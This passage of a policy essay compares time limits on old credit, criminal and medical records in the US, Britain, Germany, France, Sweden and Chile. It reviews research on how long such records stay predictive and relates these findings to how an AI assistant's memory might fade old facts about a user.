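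Proxmire said the limits came from the Associated Credit Bureaus, a trade association with over 2,200 members. It had already proposed that its members stop reporting bad news after seven years and bankruptcies after fourteen. Bureaus outside the association did not necessarily follow the guideline, so the bill would make it binding on all bureaus. Proxmire thought it unfair to "burden a consumer for life" with a bad record if he had since improved. He offered no figures on how long a missed payment helps to predict another, and it isn't clear why the association had picked seven years. People have since suggested that the number came from the biblical release of debts every seventh year, or from the deadlines for suing over a debt, but those deadlines vary from state to state.

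The association had little to lose from a law that held its competitors to its own guideline. Large bureaus also had reason to want a single federal rule, since legislators had introduced credit reporting bills in 27 states that year. The bill also protected bureaus from most defamation suits over the files they would now have to disclose. Proxmire described this protection as the other side of the bargain. But Senator Wallace Bennett of Utah, who voted for the bill, told colleagues that the need for it was "greatly exaggerated" and that insurers, banks and the firms that compiled employment reports did not support it.

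Congress cut the period for bankruptcies from fourteen years to ten in 1978, when it rewrote bankruptcy law. The seven-year period for unpaid debts has never changed. Representative Maxine Waters proposed reducing it to four years in 2014, and the industry's trade body replied that seven years had "withstood the test of time".

### Automatic sealing of US convictions

Until 1998, a bureau also had to stop reporting a conviction seven years after the case ended or the person left prison or got parole. Congress then removed the limit for convictions but kept it for arrests. Under federal law, a background-check company may now tell an employer about a shoplifting conviction from 1990, but usually not about an arrest from 2015 that didn't lead to a conviction. Some states, including California, still have their own seven-year limit for convictions.

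Clean Slate laws instead seal the court and police records that those companies use. Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* (2026) counted 13 states with such laws in April 2026, plus the District of Columbia. Pennsylvania passed the first in 2018, followed by Utah, New Jersey, Michigan, Connecticut, Delaware, Virginia, California, Colorado, Oklahoma, Minnesota, New York and, in 2025, Illinois. The state regularly searches its databases for qualifying records and seals them without an application, though the searches miss some people.

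Brookings described the typical qualifying record as an arrest without conviction, or a nonviolent misdemeanour followed by at least three years without another crime. The earliest such laws require much longer crime-free periods.

Pennsylvania originally required a ten-year wait for misdemeanours. A 2023 amendment reduced this to seven years, and to five for summary offences, the state's least serious category. It also made some drug felonies eligible after ten years. Michigan requires seven years for misdemeanours and ten for felonies. Utah's 2019 law set five years for the most minor misdemeanours (class C), six for class B and seven for class A. In class A, it covered only drug possession.

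These periods also start from different events. Michigan counts from sentencing or, for a felony, from release from prison if that is later. Utah's law counted from the date the court decided the case. Pennsylvania counts the years since a person's last conviction for any offence that carries a year or more in prison. The person must also have paid any compensation the court ordered for victims.

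In Michigan, a new conviction during the waiting period blocks automatic sealing of felonies and the more serious misdemeanours. Utah's law excluded people with too many total convictions and made anyone with a pending charge wait. Conditions like these make the waiting period a test of behaviour, so someone has to keep checking for new charges and convictions. Michigan also limits automatic sealing to two felonies and four of the more serious misdemeanours in a person's lifetime, so the state has to keep a record of what it has already sealed.

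All three states exclude many violent and sexual offences, and Michigan also excludes any crime punishable by ten years or more in prison. Brookings found similar exclusions across the country, as well as exclusions for trafficking, child abuse and terrorism. People whose records do not qualify for automatic relief can often petition a court to seal them, typically after five, seven or ten years. They may need a lawyer, and if the prosecutor objects, they have to persuade a judge at a hearing. Only a small percentage of those eligible get their records sealed this way.

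Police, prosecutors and courts keep access to sealed records in all three states, and a Michigan judge can still count a sealed conviction when sentencing someone for a later crime. Pennsylvania also gives access to state licensing bodies and to employers that federal law requires to check criminal records. Most federal databases still contain copies of sealed state records.

### Spent convictions in Britain

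Under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act, people applying for insurance or most jobs may answer questions about their past as if a spent conviction had never happened. Newspapers may still mention the conviction, but a publisher who does so out of malice can't defend a libel claim by proving that the story was true.

Parliament has shortened the periods since 1974. The original Act counted from the date of conviction. A prison sentence of up to six months became spent after seven years, one of up to two and a half years became spent after ten, and longer sentences never became spent. In England and Wales, the period now starts when the whole sentence ends, including any part served outside prison. It lasts one to seven years, with a four-year period for sentences of more than one year and up to four. Life sentences never become spent, nor do sentences of over four years for serious violent,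 sexual or terrorist offences. The periods are half as long for people convicted as children.

If an adult receives an 18-month sentence on 1 January 2024, the sentence ends on 30 June 2025 and the conviction becomes spent four years later, in the summer of 2029. Under the 1974 periods, it would have become spent in January 2034. The new rule starts the clock later, which makes it look stricter than it is, but the waiting period is much shorter.

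English law differs most from the American laws on minor offences. A fine for possessing a small amount of a drug becomes spent in England one year after the conviction. Pennsylvania and Michigan seal the equivalent record after seven years, and Utah after six or seven, depending on the drug and the amount. The American waiting periods apply to nearly every employer, which may be one reason legislators have been cautious. Parliament could be more generous to applicants for ordinary jobs because it allowed ministers to exempt sensitive jobs.

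A school or hospital in England can ask for a fuller check, which includes spent convictions until a further filter removes them. An adult conviction that did not lead to prison drops out of these checks after eleven years, unless the offence is on a list of more serious ones. A conviction that led to prison never drops out. The same small fine can therefore show up on a shop's check for one year and on a school's for eleven. AI memory does not vary by purpose in this way at present. The man's "short of money" note is as available for a question about his holiday as for one about his debts.

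### How long a private copy may last

The GDPR sets no fixed time limit for credit records. It lets a company keep personal data only as long as needed for the purpose for which the company uses it, and leaves regulators and courts to decide how long that is. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied a time limit from another law to SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau.

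The case concerned two insolvent people whom German courts had released from their remaining debts in December 2020 and March 2021. German law required the official insolvency website to publish each release for six months and then remove it. SCHUFA copied the entries into its own database and kept them for three years, as an industry code of conduct allowed. Both people asked SCHUFA to delete the entries, and it refused.

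The Court reasoned that the release was meant to let people take part in economic life again, and that a record of it counts against them when they apply for credit. German law had already set six months as the point at which the debtor's interest in a fresh start outweighs the public's interest in knowing. A private company could not keep the same information longer for its own commercial interests, even if the code of conduct allowed it, so SCHUFA had to delete its copy after six months. The Court left German judges to decide whether SCHUFA could hold a copy even during the six months. SCHUFA had already cut its period to six months in March 2023, soon after the Court's legal adviser recommended this outcome.

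In April 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne extended the principle to debts that people had paid late. Germany's public register of debtors removes an entry on proof of full payment, so the court held that SCHUFA had to delete a settled debt immediately. The Federal Court of Justice overturned that ruling in December 2025. It held that the register's period did not bind SCHUFA, which had received the information from creditors and not from the register. The industry's code could serve as a guide, provided that SCHUFA took account of unusual circumstances. The code generally allows an entry to be kept for three years after payment, or 18 months for people who paid within 100 days and have no other bad entries.

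The 2023 judgment is the closest of these precedents to the problem of derived copies in AI memory, because it bars companies from keeping a copy longer than its source. A memory entry that remains after the user has deleted the chat is such a copy. But the Court could set a time limit for the copy only because German law had set one for the original. No legislature has set one for chats, and the Federal Court's ruling suggests that a company has more freedom when it collects information directly than when it copies it from a public register.

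### Cancer and loan insurance

Lenders in Europe often expect borrowers to take out insurance that repays the loan if they die or become too ill to work. People who had recovered from cancer used to face high premiums or refusals many years afterwards. In 2016, France gave them a legal "right to be forgotten", which initially took effect ten years after treatment for most adults. The 2022 Lemoine law reduced the wait to five years for everyone and extended the right to people who had recovered from hepatitis C.

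The waiting period starts when active treatment, such as surgery, chemotherapy or radiotherapy, ends, and the person must not have relapsed. Long-term hormone therapy does not delay the start. A woman who finished chemotherapy in March 2021 and was still taking hormone tablets in April 2026 could apply for insurance on a mortgage that month without mentioning her cancer, though her hospital would still have the full file. A doctor can certify when her illness ended, which is not possible for being short of money, but the legislature still had to decide that hormone tablets did not count as active treatment.

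Besides making records expire, the Lemoine law bars insurers from asking any medical questions when the insured amount is at most €200,000 per person and the home loan ends before the borrower turns 60. Anthropic similarly does not let Claude save criminal history.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive is much weaker, with a ceiling of 15 years. Spain had already set a limit of five years, and Italy ten, or five for people who fell ill before they were 21. The directive also excludes loans secured by a mortgage, which are often the largest loans people take out and the ones for which insurance matters most. People who have had cancer therefore still depend on national law when they buy a home.

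### The rules compared

A short period with wide exceptions can protect people less than a long one with few.

| Item | Clock start | Period | Kind of forgetting | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy on a US credit report | Order for relief, usually the filing date | 10 years | Reporting ban | Loans or life insurance of $150,000 or more; jobs paying $75,000 or more |
| Charged-off debt on a US credit report | 180 days after the borrower fell behind | 7 years | Reporting ban | Same as for bankruptcy |
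| Conviction on a US background report | None | No federal limit | None | Some states set 7 years |
| Conviction in Pennsylvania | Most recent conviction for an offence carrying a year or more in prison | 5 years for summary offences, 7 for misdemeanours, 10 for some drug felonies | Sealing | Many violent, sexual and firearms offences; unpaid compensation to victims |
| Conviction in Michigan | Sentencing, or release from prison for a felony if later | 7 years for misdemeanours, 10 for felonies | Sealing | Many violent offences; crimes carrying 10 years or more; lifetime caps |
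| Conviction in Utah (2019 law) | Court's decision in the case | 5 to 7 years, misdemeanours only | Sealing | Many violent and sexual offences; too many convictions; pending charges |
| Prison sentence in England and Wales | End of the whole sentence | 1, 4 or 7 years, by length of sentence | Use ban | Sensitive jobs; life sentences; the gravest offences |
| Release from debts in Germany, as held by a credit bureau | Court's decision to release the person | 6 months | Deletion | None for copies from the public register |
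| Past cancer in France | End of active treatment | 5 years | Use ban | Relapse |
| Past cancer under the EU directive | End of treatment | Up to 15 years, as each country decides | Use ban | Loans secured by a mortgage |

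## How long does old information about a person stay useful?

Senator Proxmire offered no figures when he asked Congress for a seven-year limit on reporting bad debts, and other bodies have picked the same number with as little evidence. The US Transportation Security Administration looks back seven years for certain crimes when it decides who may enter secure areas of ports. *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (Blumstein and Nakamura, 2009) suggests that seven years may be common because five seems too short and ten too long.

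Criminologists use the term "time to redemption" for how long someone has to stay out of trouble before an old arrest stops being a useful warning. Their estimates run from about three years to more than twenty. Much of that spread comes from different choices about how much extra risk an employer should accept, which can't be settled with data.

### Measuring the time to redemption

The method follows people from a first arrest or conviction and works out their risk of a new one in each later year:

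h(t) = people with a new arrest in year t ÷ people with no new arrest before year t

Suppose 1,000 people are arrested for the first time, and 200 of them are arrested again within a year. The risk of a second arrest in the first year is 20%. If 80 of the remaining 800 are arrested again during the next year, the risk in that year is 10%. The 10% figure excludes the 200 people who were rearrested in the first year, so it applies to the applicant an employer wants to know about, someone with an old arrest and none since. A person reaches redemption when this risk falls to that of a comparison group.

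Blumstein and Nakamura applied the method to New York State's records of more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest was in 1980, which they could follow for 27 years. They first compared them with all New Yorkers of the same age. These are the years without a new arrest that it took for the two risks to meet:

| First arrest for | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
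| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

How long a record stayed useful depended on the person's age as well as the offence. A record of a robbery at 20 stopped being useful sooner than one of a burglary at 16, yet the American sealing laws in the previous section set the waiting period mainly by the seriousness of the crime. English law does take age into account, but it halves the period for people convicted as children, while in New York the youngest group's risk took longest to fall. Parliament had a good reason to halve the period, because the case for a second chance is strongest for children, but the reason cannot be that their records stop being useful sooner.

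The comparison with all New Yorkers sets a lenient standard, because they include people with long criminal records. The two risks met at about 10% a year. The general figure also counted every arrest, so one man with four arrests in a year raised it as much as four men with one each, whereas the figure for the 1980 group counted only each person's next arrest. That mismatch and the lack of data on arrests in other states both make the times in the table too short. But New York left sealed records out of the data, which Blumstein and Nakamura thought made the times somewhat too long.

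### Compared with whom?

An employer with several applicants may want to compare someone who has an old arrest with someone who has none. In New York, the risk for people who had never had an arrest was under 3% a year even at 16, and lower at later ages. The risk for people with an old arrest came very close to this but was still slightly higher after twenty years. On this comparison, redemption never quite arrives unless the employer tolerates some difference. Blumstein and Nakamura therefore looked for the first year in which

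h(t) ≤ n(t) + δ

where n(t) is the risk for a person of the same age with no arrests, and δ is the extra risk the employer will accept. With δ at five percentage points, people first arrested at 18 needed 4.8 years after a property crime and 8.0 after a violent one. These figures use the top of the margin of error for h(t), to avoid declaring someone redeemed on thin data. The best estimates were 4.2 and 7.0 years.

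When the starting risk is under 3%, allowing five extra percentage points means accepting someone at least two and a half times as likely to be arrested that year. Sedgwick (2010), in *Overview of Selected Current Research on the Usefulness of Criminal Background Check*, asked why an employer should accept that. He estimated from their graph that, without any allowance, a person arrested at 18 would have to wait until about 41. Sedgwick had run the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, and he wrote this critique for the Consumer Data Industry Association, the successor to the trade association that had proposed the seven-year limit. Its members sell background checks, but his objection is sound. An employer can learn from the research how much extra risk remains after eight years, but not whether to accept it.

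A later study by the same researchers shows how much depends on this choice. In *Extension of Current Estimates of Redemption Times* (2012), Blumstein and Nakamura replaced the comparison groups with two fixed levels of risk. They used New Yorkers with a first arrest in 1980, 1985 or 1990 that led to a conviction. For those aged 19 or 20 at the time, the average waits in years were:

| First arrest for | Until risk falls to 10% a year | Until risk falls to 3% a year |
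|---|---|---|
| Property crime | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| Drugs | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Violent crime | 4.5 | 12.3 |

Using the stricter standard instead of the looser one added five to eight years to the wait. The choice among the three arrest years changed the wait by at most two and a half years, even though crime and policing in New York had changed a great deal over the decade. Waits in Florida and Illinois were broadly similar for property and violent crime, but for drugs, the wait for 3% was under eight years in Florida and over fourteen in Illinois. Sample size may explain some of that gap, because using the top of the margin of error lengthens the wait when the data include fewer people.

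Studies that report a single number usually base it on a comparison of this kind. Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway studied 13,160 males born in Philadelphia in 1958 for *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism* (2006). According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile *Megan Kurlychek*, the risks for people with and without records became similar, but not equal, after six or seven years. Sedgwick quotes the underlying figures for men with one arrest at 18 and none in the next seven years. In the two years after that, 7.2% were arrested again and nearly 93% were not. He calculated that the rate of new arrests was five and a half times the rate for men with no record.

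*Enduring risk?* (Kurlychek et al., 2007) used police records of people born in 1942 in Racine, Wisconsin, and found that after about seven years there was little or no distinguishable difference in the risk of new offenses between people with and without a criminal record. This finding is weaker than it sounds because, as Blumstein and Nakamura pointed out, smaller samples have wider margins of error, which make real differences easier to miss.

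The choice of comparison matters most for people with long records. *Predictive Value of Criminal Background Checks* (Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland, 2011) followed people convicted in the Netherlands. Young first offenders came to resemble people without convictions after about ten years, and older ones did so sooner. People with extensive records took over twenty years or never did. By contrast, *Providing Another Chance* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) analysed convictions of more than a million people in North Carolina and found that even those with the longest records eventually reached a low risk. It defined low risk as the level at which the least risky convicted people had started, which is much easier to reach than the level of people with no convictions.

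The usual method also sets different standards for different people. *Redeemed Compared to Whom?* (DeWitt, Bushway and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two applicants who have each gone ten years without an arrest, one convicted at 20 and the other at 30. The method compares the first with 30-year-olds and the second with 40-year-olds, whose risk is lower, so the older applicant has to be safer to pass. The same firm may also hire 25-year-olds with no record who are riskier than either. In data on 139,697 people hired for entry-level long-term care jobs in New York, many workers without a record would have failed the standards researchers had proposed for people with one. The paper recommends a single limit for everyone, set at a level most people without records can meet.

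Sedgwick had noticed the same overlap but drew the opposite conclusion about disclosure. He argued that if a 41-year-old with one old offence is safer than a 19-year-old with none, employers need more information, including how risk varies with age. The extra information would help the 41-year-old only if employers used the figures as carefully as a statistician would.

*Evaluating the Impact of "Old" Criminal Conviction Decision Guidelines on Subsequent Employment* (Denver, 2017) summarised the field's estimates as seven to ten years on average. Michigan's waits of seven years for misdemeanours and ten for felonies fall within that range. These periods are therefore defensible, but five years for a property crime or twelve for a violent one would be equally so, depending on how much risk a legislature will accept. The evidence also doesn't show that waiting makes anyone safer. In *Statement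 of Shawn D. Bushway*, Bushway warned the US employment regulator that time since conviction may be only a good signal of who has changed, and that a year in the same job is another.

### What economists say about hiding true facts

In *The Right of Privacy* (1978), the legal scholar Richard Posner compared people who hide a discreditable past to sellers who hide defects in their goods. The economist George Stigler made a similar argument in 1980. When lenders cannot tell good borrowers from bad, the good borrowers pay for the losses on the bad ones.

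Suppose 90 borrowers each have a 2% chance of defaulting and 10 have a 20% chance, and a default loses the whole loan. Ignoring other costs, a lender breaks even at an interest rate of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the chance of default. With full records, the safe borrowers pay about 2% and the risky ones 25%. If the law hides the records that distinguish the two groups, everyone pays about 4%, because the average chance of default is 3.8%. On a loan of $1,000, each safe borrower then pays about $19 more and each risky one about $210 less.

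The strength of this objection depends on how well the hidden record predicts what a person will do. It is strongest for bankruptcies, which still helped to predict repayment after they had left US credit reports, as the next section explains. It is weak for an assistant that uses memory only to help its user. If the man's assistant forgets that he was short of money in 2024, no other customer pays for his hostel or hotel. The objection would be stronger if the memory helped to decide what credit he could get.

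The example also leaves out how people respond to having a record. Elul and Gottardi (2008), in *Bankruptcy*, modelled entrepreneurs who borrow repeatedly for risky projects and can choose how hard to work at them. In a much simplified version, an entrepreneur makes the effort if

q(G − B) > c

where G is the value of a clean record for future borrowing, B is the value of a record with a default on it, q is how much effort reduces the chance of default, and c is the cost of the effort. Take G = 100, B = 20, q = 0.2 and c = 10. Effort is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16, more than it costs, so he works hard. Once he has defaulted, however, a second default makes his record little worse, and he has almost no reason to try.

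If the law erases defaults after some years, B rises to 40, because the damage is temporary, and G falls to 95, because lenders know that some people with clean records have defaulted. Effort is now worth 0.2 × 55 = 11, which is still just enough. Once the default is erased, the entrepreneur has a clean record to protect, so he works hard again. If the law erased defaults immediately, B would almost equal G and nobody would make the effort. Erasing defaults can thus weaken the incentive to work hard before a default and restore it afterwards, and whether it helps overall depends on which effect is larger.

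In the version published in 2015, Elul and Gottardi add that forgetting has to come from regulation. This fits Pfitzmann's objection to voluntary expiry dates.

In *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2024) found a benefit of erasing records that does not depend on effort. In their model, sellers switch between good and bad quality at random, and buyers leave feedback. If the average seller is poor and records last forever, a seller with a bad review gets no more customers, so nobody finds out if that seller has improved, and trade eventually collapses. Erasing old reviews gets buyers to try these sellers again. The best policy in the model keeps good reviews for a short time and bad ones for a long but limited time. Deleting good reviews early returns proven sellers to the group with no reviews, which gives buyers more reason to try sellers in that group. US credit law also limits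 how long bad entries last, but not good ones.

Short records have a drawback too, because a market has to test a seller again whenever the evidence of the last test disappears. Kaya and Roy (2020) modelled such a market in *Market Screening with Limited Records*. In their model, longer records reduce this testing but also give a poor seller more reason to try to pass as a good one, since a single success earns trust for longer.

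These models all treat an item as either present or gone. In *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (2020), Alessandro Bonatti and Gonzalo Cisternas studied a score in which old signals fade. Each purchase adds to a consumer's score, and its contribution shrinks exponentially with age. Firms use the score to guess what the consumer will pay. Consumers who know this buy less to keep their scores, and therefore later prices, down. Firms in the model prefer a score that gives old purchases more weight than accurate prediction would justify, because consumers then hold back less. A company that chooses its own rate of fading may therefore have a commercial reason to choose a slow one, even when this makes its forecasts less accurate. Consumers in the model also do worse when they cannot see their scores, which is relevant to an assistant whose visible summary leaves out some of what it has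 stored.

In these models, the best limit can fall between immediate forgetting and permanent memory, and where it falls depends on how fast people change and how much they respond to being watched. None of the models gives a number of years that a legislature could copy.

### A cut-off or a half-life

A common formula for down-weighting is

weight = 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

where the half-life is the time in which an item loses half its weight. Here is a half-life of one year beside a two-year cut-off:

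| Age of the item | Weight with a one-year half-life | Weight with a two-year cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 50% | 100% |
| Just under 2 years | 25% | 100% |
| Just over 2 years | 25% | 0 |
| 3 years | 12.5% | 0 |
| 5 years | 3% | 0 |

The half-life discounts information more heavily at first and less heavily later. If a user mentions a topic at a steady rate, chats more than two years old make up a quarter of the total weight under this half-life.

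If the man asked about payday loans and late rent in October 2024, each question has a weight of 0.22 in December 2026. If he mentioned his new salary a month ago, that mention has a weight of 0.94, more than any one of the old questions. But five old questions together weigh 1.11, so a bad month in which he asked for help repeatedly could still outweigh his present job. If he has never mentioned the job, down-weighting may have no effect. A system that takes a weighted average divides by the total weight, so a single old signal keeps its full influence when there are no others, because 0.22 ÷ 0.22 is 1. The two-year cut-off would have counted every question in full until October 2026 and then removed them all.

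The risk of a new arrest falls steadily and does not drop suddenly on an anniversary, so giving a criminal record gradually less weight predicts that risk better than disregarding the record after a fixed date. *Resetting the Record* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, described time since the last conviction as the most reliable single predictor of future behaviour. *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (2022), by Bushway and colleagues at RAND, proposed a "reset principle" of estimating a person's risk as it stands on the day of the background check, instead of relying on an estimate from the day of conviction or release. *Safe to Hire* (2026), by Chase, Bushway and colleagues, presented a model that predicts risk from a candidate's record, using data from seven states between 1992 and 2021. The model did better than some existing approaches, though problems with fairness and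 practical use remain.

However, a better forecast does not give an applicant a second chance, because an employer who receives a low risk score still learns that he has a conviction and may reject him for that alone. A cut-off hides the conviction from a date the applicant can work out in advance.

### How quickly facts about users go stale

Technology companies often defend long retention by saying that old data improves their products. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker tested this claim in *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), using changes in how long search engines kept their logs. They found little evidence that shorter retention made searches less accurate. This is evidence against keeping everything just in case, but a search engine learns mostly from what millions of people look for. An assistant that forgets a fact about one user can't fill it in from other people's data.

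In *Time and the Value of Data* (2020), Ehsan Valavi, Joel Hestness and colleagues trained models to predict the next word in Reddit discussions. They found that 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text was about as useful for this task as 50 megabytes of current text, which would mean a half-life of seven years if the decline were steady. But the models were learning how people write, which changes much more slowly than one person's job or bank balance.

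Researchers who test assistants' memory have mostly measured whether models notice a change in the user, rather than how often such changes happen. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), by Bowen Jiang, Zhuoqun Hao and colleagues, tested models on long chat histories written for simulated users whose preferences shifted over time. The models had to choose replies that suited the user's current situation. Leading models of early 2025 chose correctly only about half the time, though newer ones may well do better. The test cannot supply a half-life, because the researchers decided when each simulated user changed. The chat histories also contain some sign of the change, whereas a real user who starts earning more may never mention it.

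Any measured rate of decay would have to differ by type of fact. "User's report is due on Friday" is useless by Saturday, while "User is allergic to peanuts" may be true for life. With a one-year half-life, the allergy would keep only 3% of its weight after five years. An assistant that ignored the allergy when suggesting a recipe could do far more harm than one that recommended a hostel.

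## What happens when bad credit records expire?

When a bankruptcy reaches its time limit, it disappears from the borrower's credit report, but his job, debts and habits stay the same. Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside rule changes one thing about some people but not about similar people, as a researcher would in a trial. If lenders then start offering the borrower credit cards, the missing record is very probably the reason.

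Researchers can learn much more about the effects of a bad record from its removal than from its arrival. People often file for bankruptcy after losing a job, falling ill or getting divorced, and any of these could harm their prospects with or without a record. But the removal date follows from a filing date years earlier. Studies in several countries have found that people usually borrow more once a bad record is removed. Measuring how much expiry costs borrowers with clean records is harder, as is finding out how people behave when they know that a default will eventually expire.

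### Old bankruptcies and new credit cards

Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, used reports from the credit bureau Experian to follow Americans from July 1994 to September 1997. About 44,000 of them had a bankruptcy on file at the start, and 20,000 did not. All the bankruptcies were under Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code, which cancels most debts in exchange for any property the person is not entitled to keep. Bureaus have to stop reporting these bankruptcies after ten years.

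The effect of removing a bankruptcy depended on what else was in the credit report. People whose credit scores were between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the general population before the removal moved ahead of another 19% of the population in the year the bankruptcy disappeared. People in the bottom tenth gained almost nothing, presumably because their reports contained plenty of other negative information. Lenders reacted quickly, and total credit card limits for people who had started between the 33rd and 50th percentiles rose by about $1,800 more than in an ordinary year.

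Musto then checked whether this new credit was justified. He used each person's score from July 1994, when lenders could still see the bankruptcy, to predict their later score. In April 1996, people whose bankruptcy record had expired scored about 6 points above the prediction, but by September 1997 they scored about 8 points below it. They were also more likely than predicted to be at least 30 days behind on a debt, and they owed about $8,200 more. Musto called the removal "market efficiency in reverse", because lenders who knew less had lent too much.

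That conclusion depends on the people he used for comparison, who had no bankruptcy on file. Former bankrupts might have done worse than other people with the same score even if the record had stayed. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, avoided this problem by comparing bankrupts with other bankrupts. Under Chapter 13, people repay part of what they owe over three to five years. The law lets bureaus report these cases for ten years too, but the three national bureaus voluntarily drop completed ones after seven. Between the seventh and tenth years, Chapter 13 filers have therefore lost the record and Chapter 7 filers have not. The effect of losing it is

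effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

where A is the average outcome for Chapter 13 filers, B is the average for Chapter 7 filers, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the seven-year mark. The two groups do not have to be alike, and they were not, since 41% of the Chapter 13 filers had a mortgage and only 33% of the others did. The method does assume that without the removal, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Their outcomes had moved almost exactly in parallel until then, which makes the assumption reasonable.

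After bankruptcies disappeared from people's credit records, their credit scores rose by 9 points, from an average of 594. Three years later, their card limits were $1,328 higher than they would have been otherwise, an increase of about half, and their card balances were $781 higher. The share with a mortgage rose by two percentage points within a year, but only among people whose records disappeared between 2008 and 2011, when mortgage lenders had become strict. During the earlier boom, people with a bankruptcy on file could often get a mortgage anyway. *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals* (Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney, 2017) studied 246,000 people and found that scores, card limits and balances rose after the removal of charged-off debts as well as bankruptcies.

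Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that the gain in scores shrank over time, but they saw no sign of Musto's later reversal in the three years they could observe. They report that Gross, Notowidigdo and Wang did not find one either, in another study of card borrowing. The reversal is probably not a general result, since Dobbie and colleagues had a better comparison group and a larger sample than Musto. But they showed with a different test that Musto was right that lenders lose useful information.

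### Lenders and employers

Many American employers check applicants' credit reports, and in one survey 52% of respondents thought that employers typically use credit scores in hiring. Dobbie and colleagues matched bankruptcy filings to the earnings records of about 3.5 million people. They estimated that removing a bankruptcy from a person's credit report raised employment by only 0.2 percentage points after three years. They could rule out increases of more than 0.4 percentage points in employment or 0.4% in earnings. The effects were also small for nearly every demographic group and in the weak job market after the financial crisis.

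To explain why lenders reacted and employers did not, the researchers looked at people whose bankruptcies had recently left their reports. The researchers could still see these bankruptcies, though new lenders and employers could not. They compared these people with others who had never filed, adjusting for credit score when comparing loans and for industry and starting wage when comparing jobs.

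| Outcome over the next three years | People who never filed | Difference for people with a hidden bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Fell behind on a credit card | 19.3% | 5.2 points higher |
| Fell behind on a mortgage | 11.7% | 11.1 points higher |
| Still in the same job at the end | 35.2% | No more than 0.9 points |

A bankruptcy that had just expired still nearly doubled the expected rate of mortgage trouble, but it barely predicted whether someone would keep a job. On this evidence, a single limit for all uses is hard to defend. If the law aimed only to remove stale information, it would let lenders see a bankruptcy for longer than employers can. US law partly does the opposite, because its exception for better-paid jobs lets some employers see old bankruptcies. The study did not measure theft or other misconduct at work, which some employers say they worry about, so it does not rule out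 every reason for employers to check.

If an assistant has noted that someone is short of money, it could likewise use that note for longer when answering questions about debt than when answering questions about holidays.

Since 2007, eleven US states have gone further and restricted employers' credit checks. The studies that Dobbie and colleagues review found different effects. Friedberg and colleagues found that unemployed people who had struggled to pay their bills became 25% more likely to find work, while Bartik and Nelson found that Black workers became less likely to find work. One possible explanation is that employers who could not check an applicant's credit relied on cruder guesses about who was reliable, which would be a pooling effect in hiring. But most of the bans came around the 2008 recession, and these studies could not identify the individuals with bad reports. Dobbie and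 colleagues could identify people with bankruptcies, and found that the bans made no significant difference to them.

### Sweden shortens the wait

A study of one person's record expiring on schedule cannot show what would happen if legislators shortened the period for everyone, because lenders would know about the change and could adjust. Sweden made such a change in October 2003. Its leading credit bureau had been deleting expired defaults once a year, usually on 31 December, so a default from January could stay on file for nearly four years and one from December for just over three. Under the new rule, the bureau had to delete each default exactly three years after it arose, which cut the average time on file from 42 months to 36.

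In *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, Bos and Nakamura (2014) first studied people whose last default had disappeared from their credit reports. Their loan applications nearly doubled, and their number of loans and total available credit grew by more than half. Their credit scores improved, then slipped a little, but stayed much better than before for at least two years. This also differs from what Musto found, and here the type of record may explain the difference. Swedish defaults include unpaid parking tickets, disputed bills and debts as small as 100 kronor, about $13. Some reflect forgetfulness rather than an inability to pay, so removing them can make a credit report more accurate.

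Lenders evidently became choosier after the government announced the change in March 2003, since a clean file was now less informative. The average score of people who received loans improved, while the average score of applicants stayed about the same. This made it harder for people who had never defaulted to get a loan at any given score. Total unsecured lending still grew, but it had been growing before the change, so the shorter period may not be the reason. Bos and Nakamura concluded only that they could not rule out that the shorter period was an improvement.

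The change also let Bos and Nakamura compare people who had waited for different lengths of time. Those who defaulted in early 2000 had waited about three years and five months, while those who defaulted a year later waited exactly three years. A random sample of the population contained only 263 such people, too few for firm conclusions, so they added about 4,600 customers of pawnbrokers. Among these customers, those with the shorter wait were more likely to default again one to two years after removal, even though both groups by then faced the same rule. Bos and Nakamura suggest that people learned from experience how severe the penalty was. They also suggest that a longer wait may give people who are likely to default again more time to do so, and therefore to drop out of the comparison.

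Bad credit records seem to affect work much more in Sweden than in the United States. Bos and Liberman used the same change in the law and found that people whose defaults disappeared earlier were more likely to have a job, less likely to be self-employed, and better paid. In a later version of the study, written with Breza and also based on pawnbrokers' customers, the gains over the following year were about 3 percentage points in employment and 7% in earnings. The employment gain is about fifteen times the American estimate.

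Dobbie and colleagues explain the gap by saying that default is much rarer in Sweden, so employers there treat it as a worse sign. They cite surveys in which under 1% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage and 20.8% of American households were late on some debt. But Bos and Nakamura, who count only serious defaults in credit files, put the rates at 7% of Swedes and 9% of Americans, which are close. Other differences may matter more. The Swedish defaults were about three years old when they disappeared, and the American bankruptcies were seven. Pawnbrokers' customers also tend to have less secure jobs than the average person who files for bankruptcy, although the American study found little effect even among people who seemed most at risk. Finally, a Swedish credit file does not show the date of a default, so employers cannot discount an old one, and it counts fully until it disappears,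 as under a strict cut-off with no down-weighting.

### Who paid for Chile's clean slate

In February 2012, Chile required its credit bureaus to stop reporting the existing defaults of anyone who owed less than 2.5 million pesos in total, about $5,000. This covered about 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. Politicians presented it as relief for people who got into difficulty after the February 2010 earthquake. Banks could still see defaults on loans from other banks, because the banking regulator shared those separately, but they could no longer see unpaid store cards, utility bills or bounced cheques.

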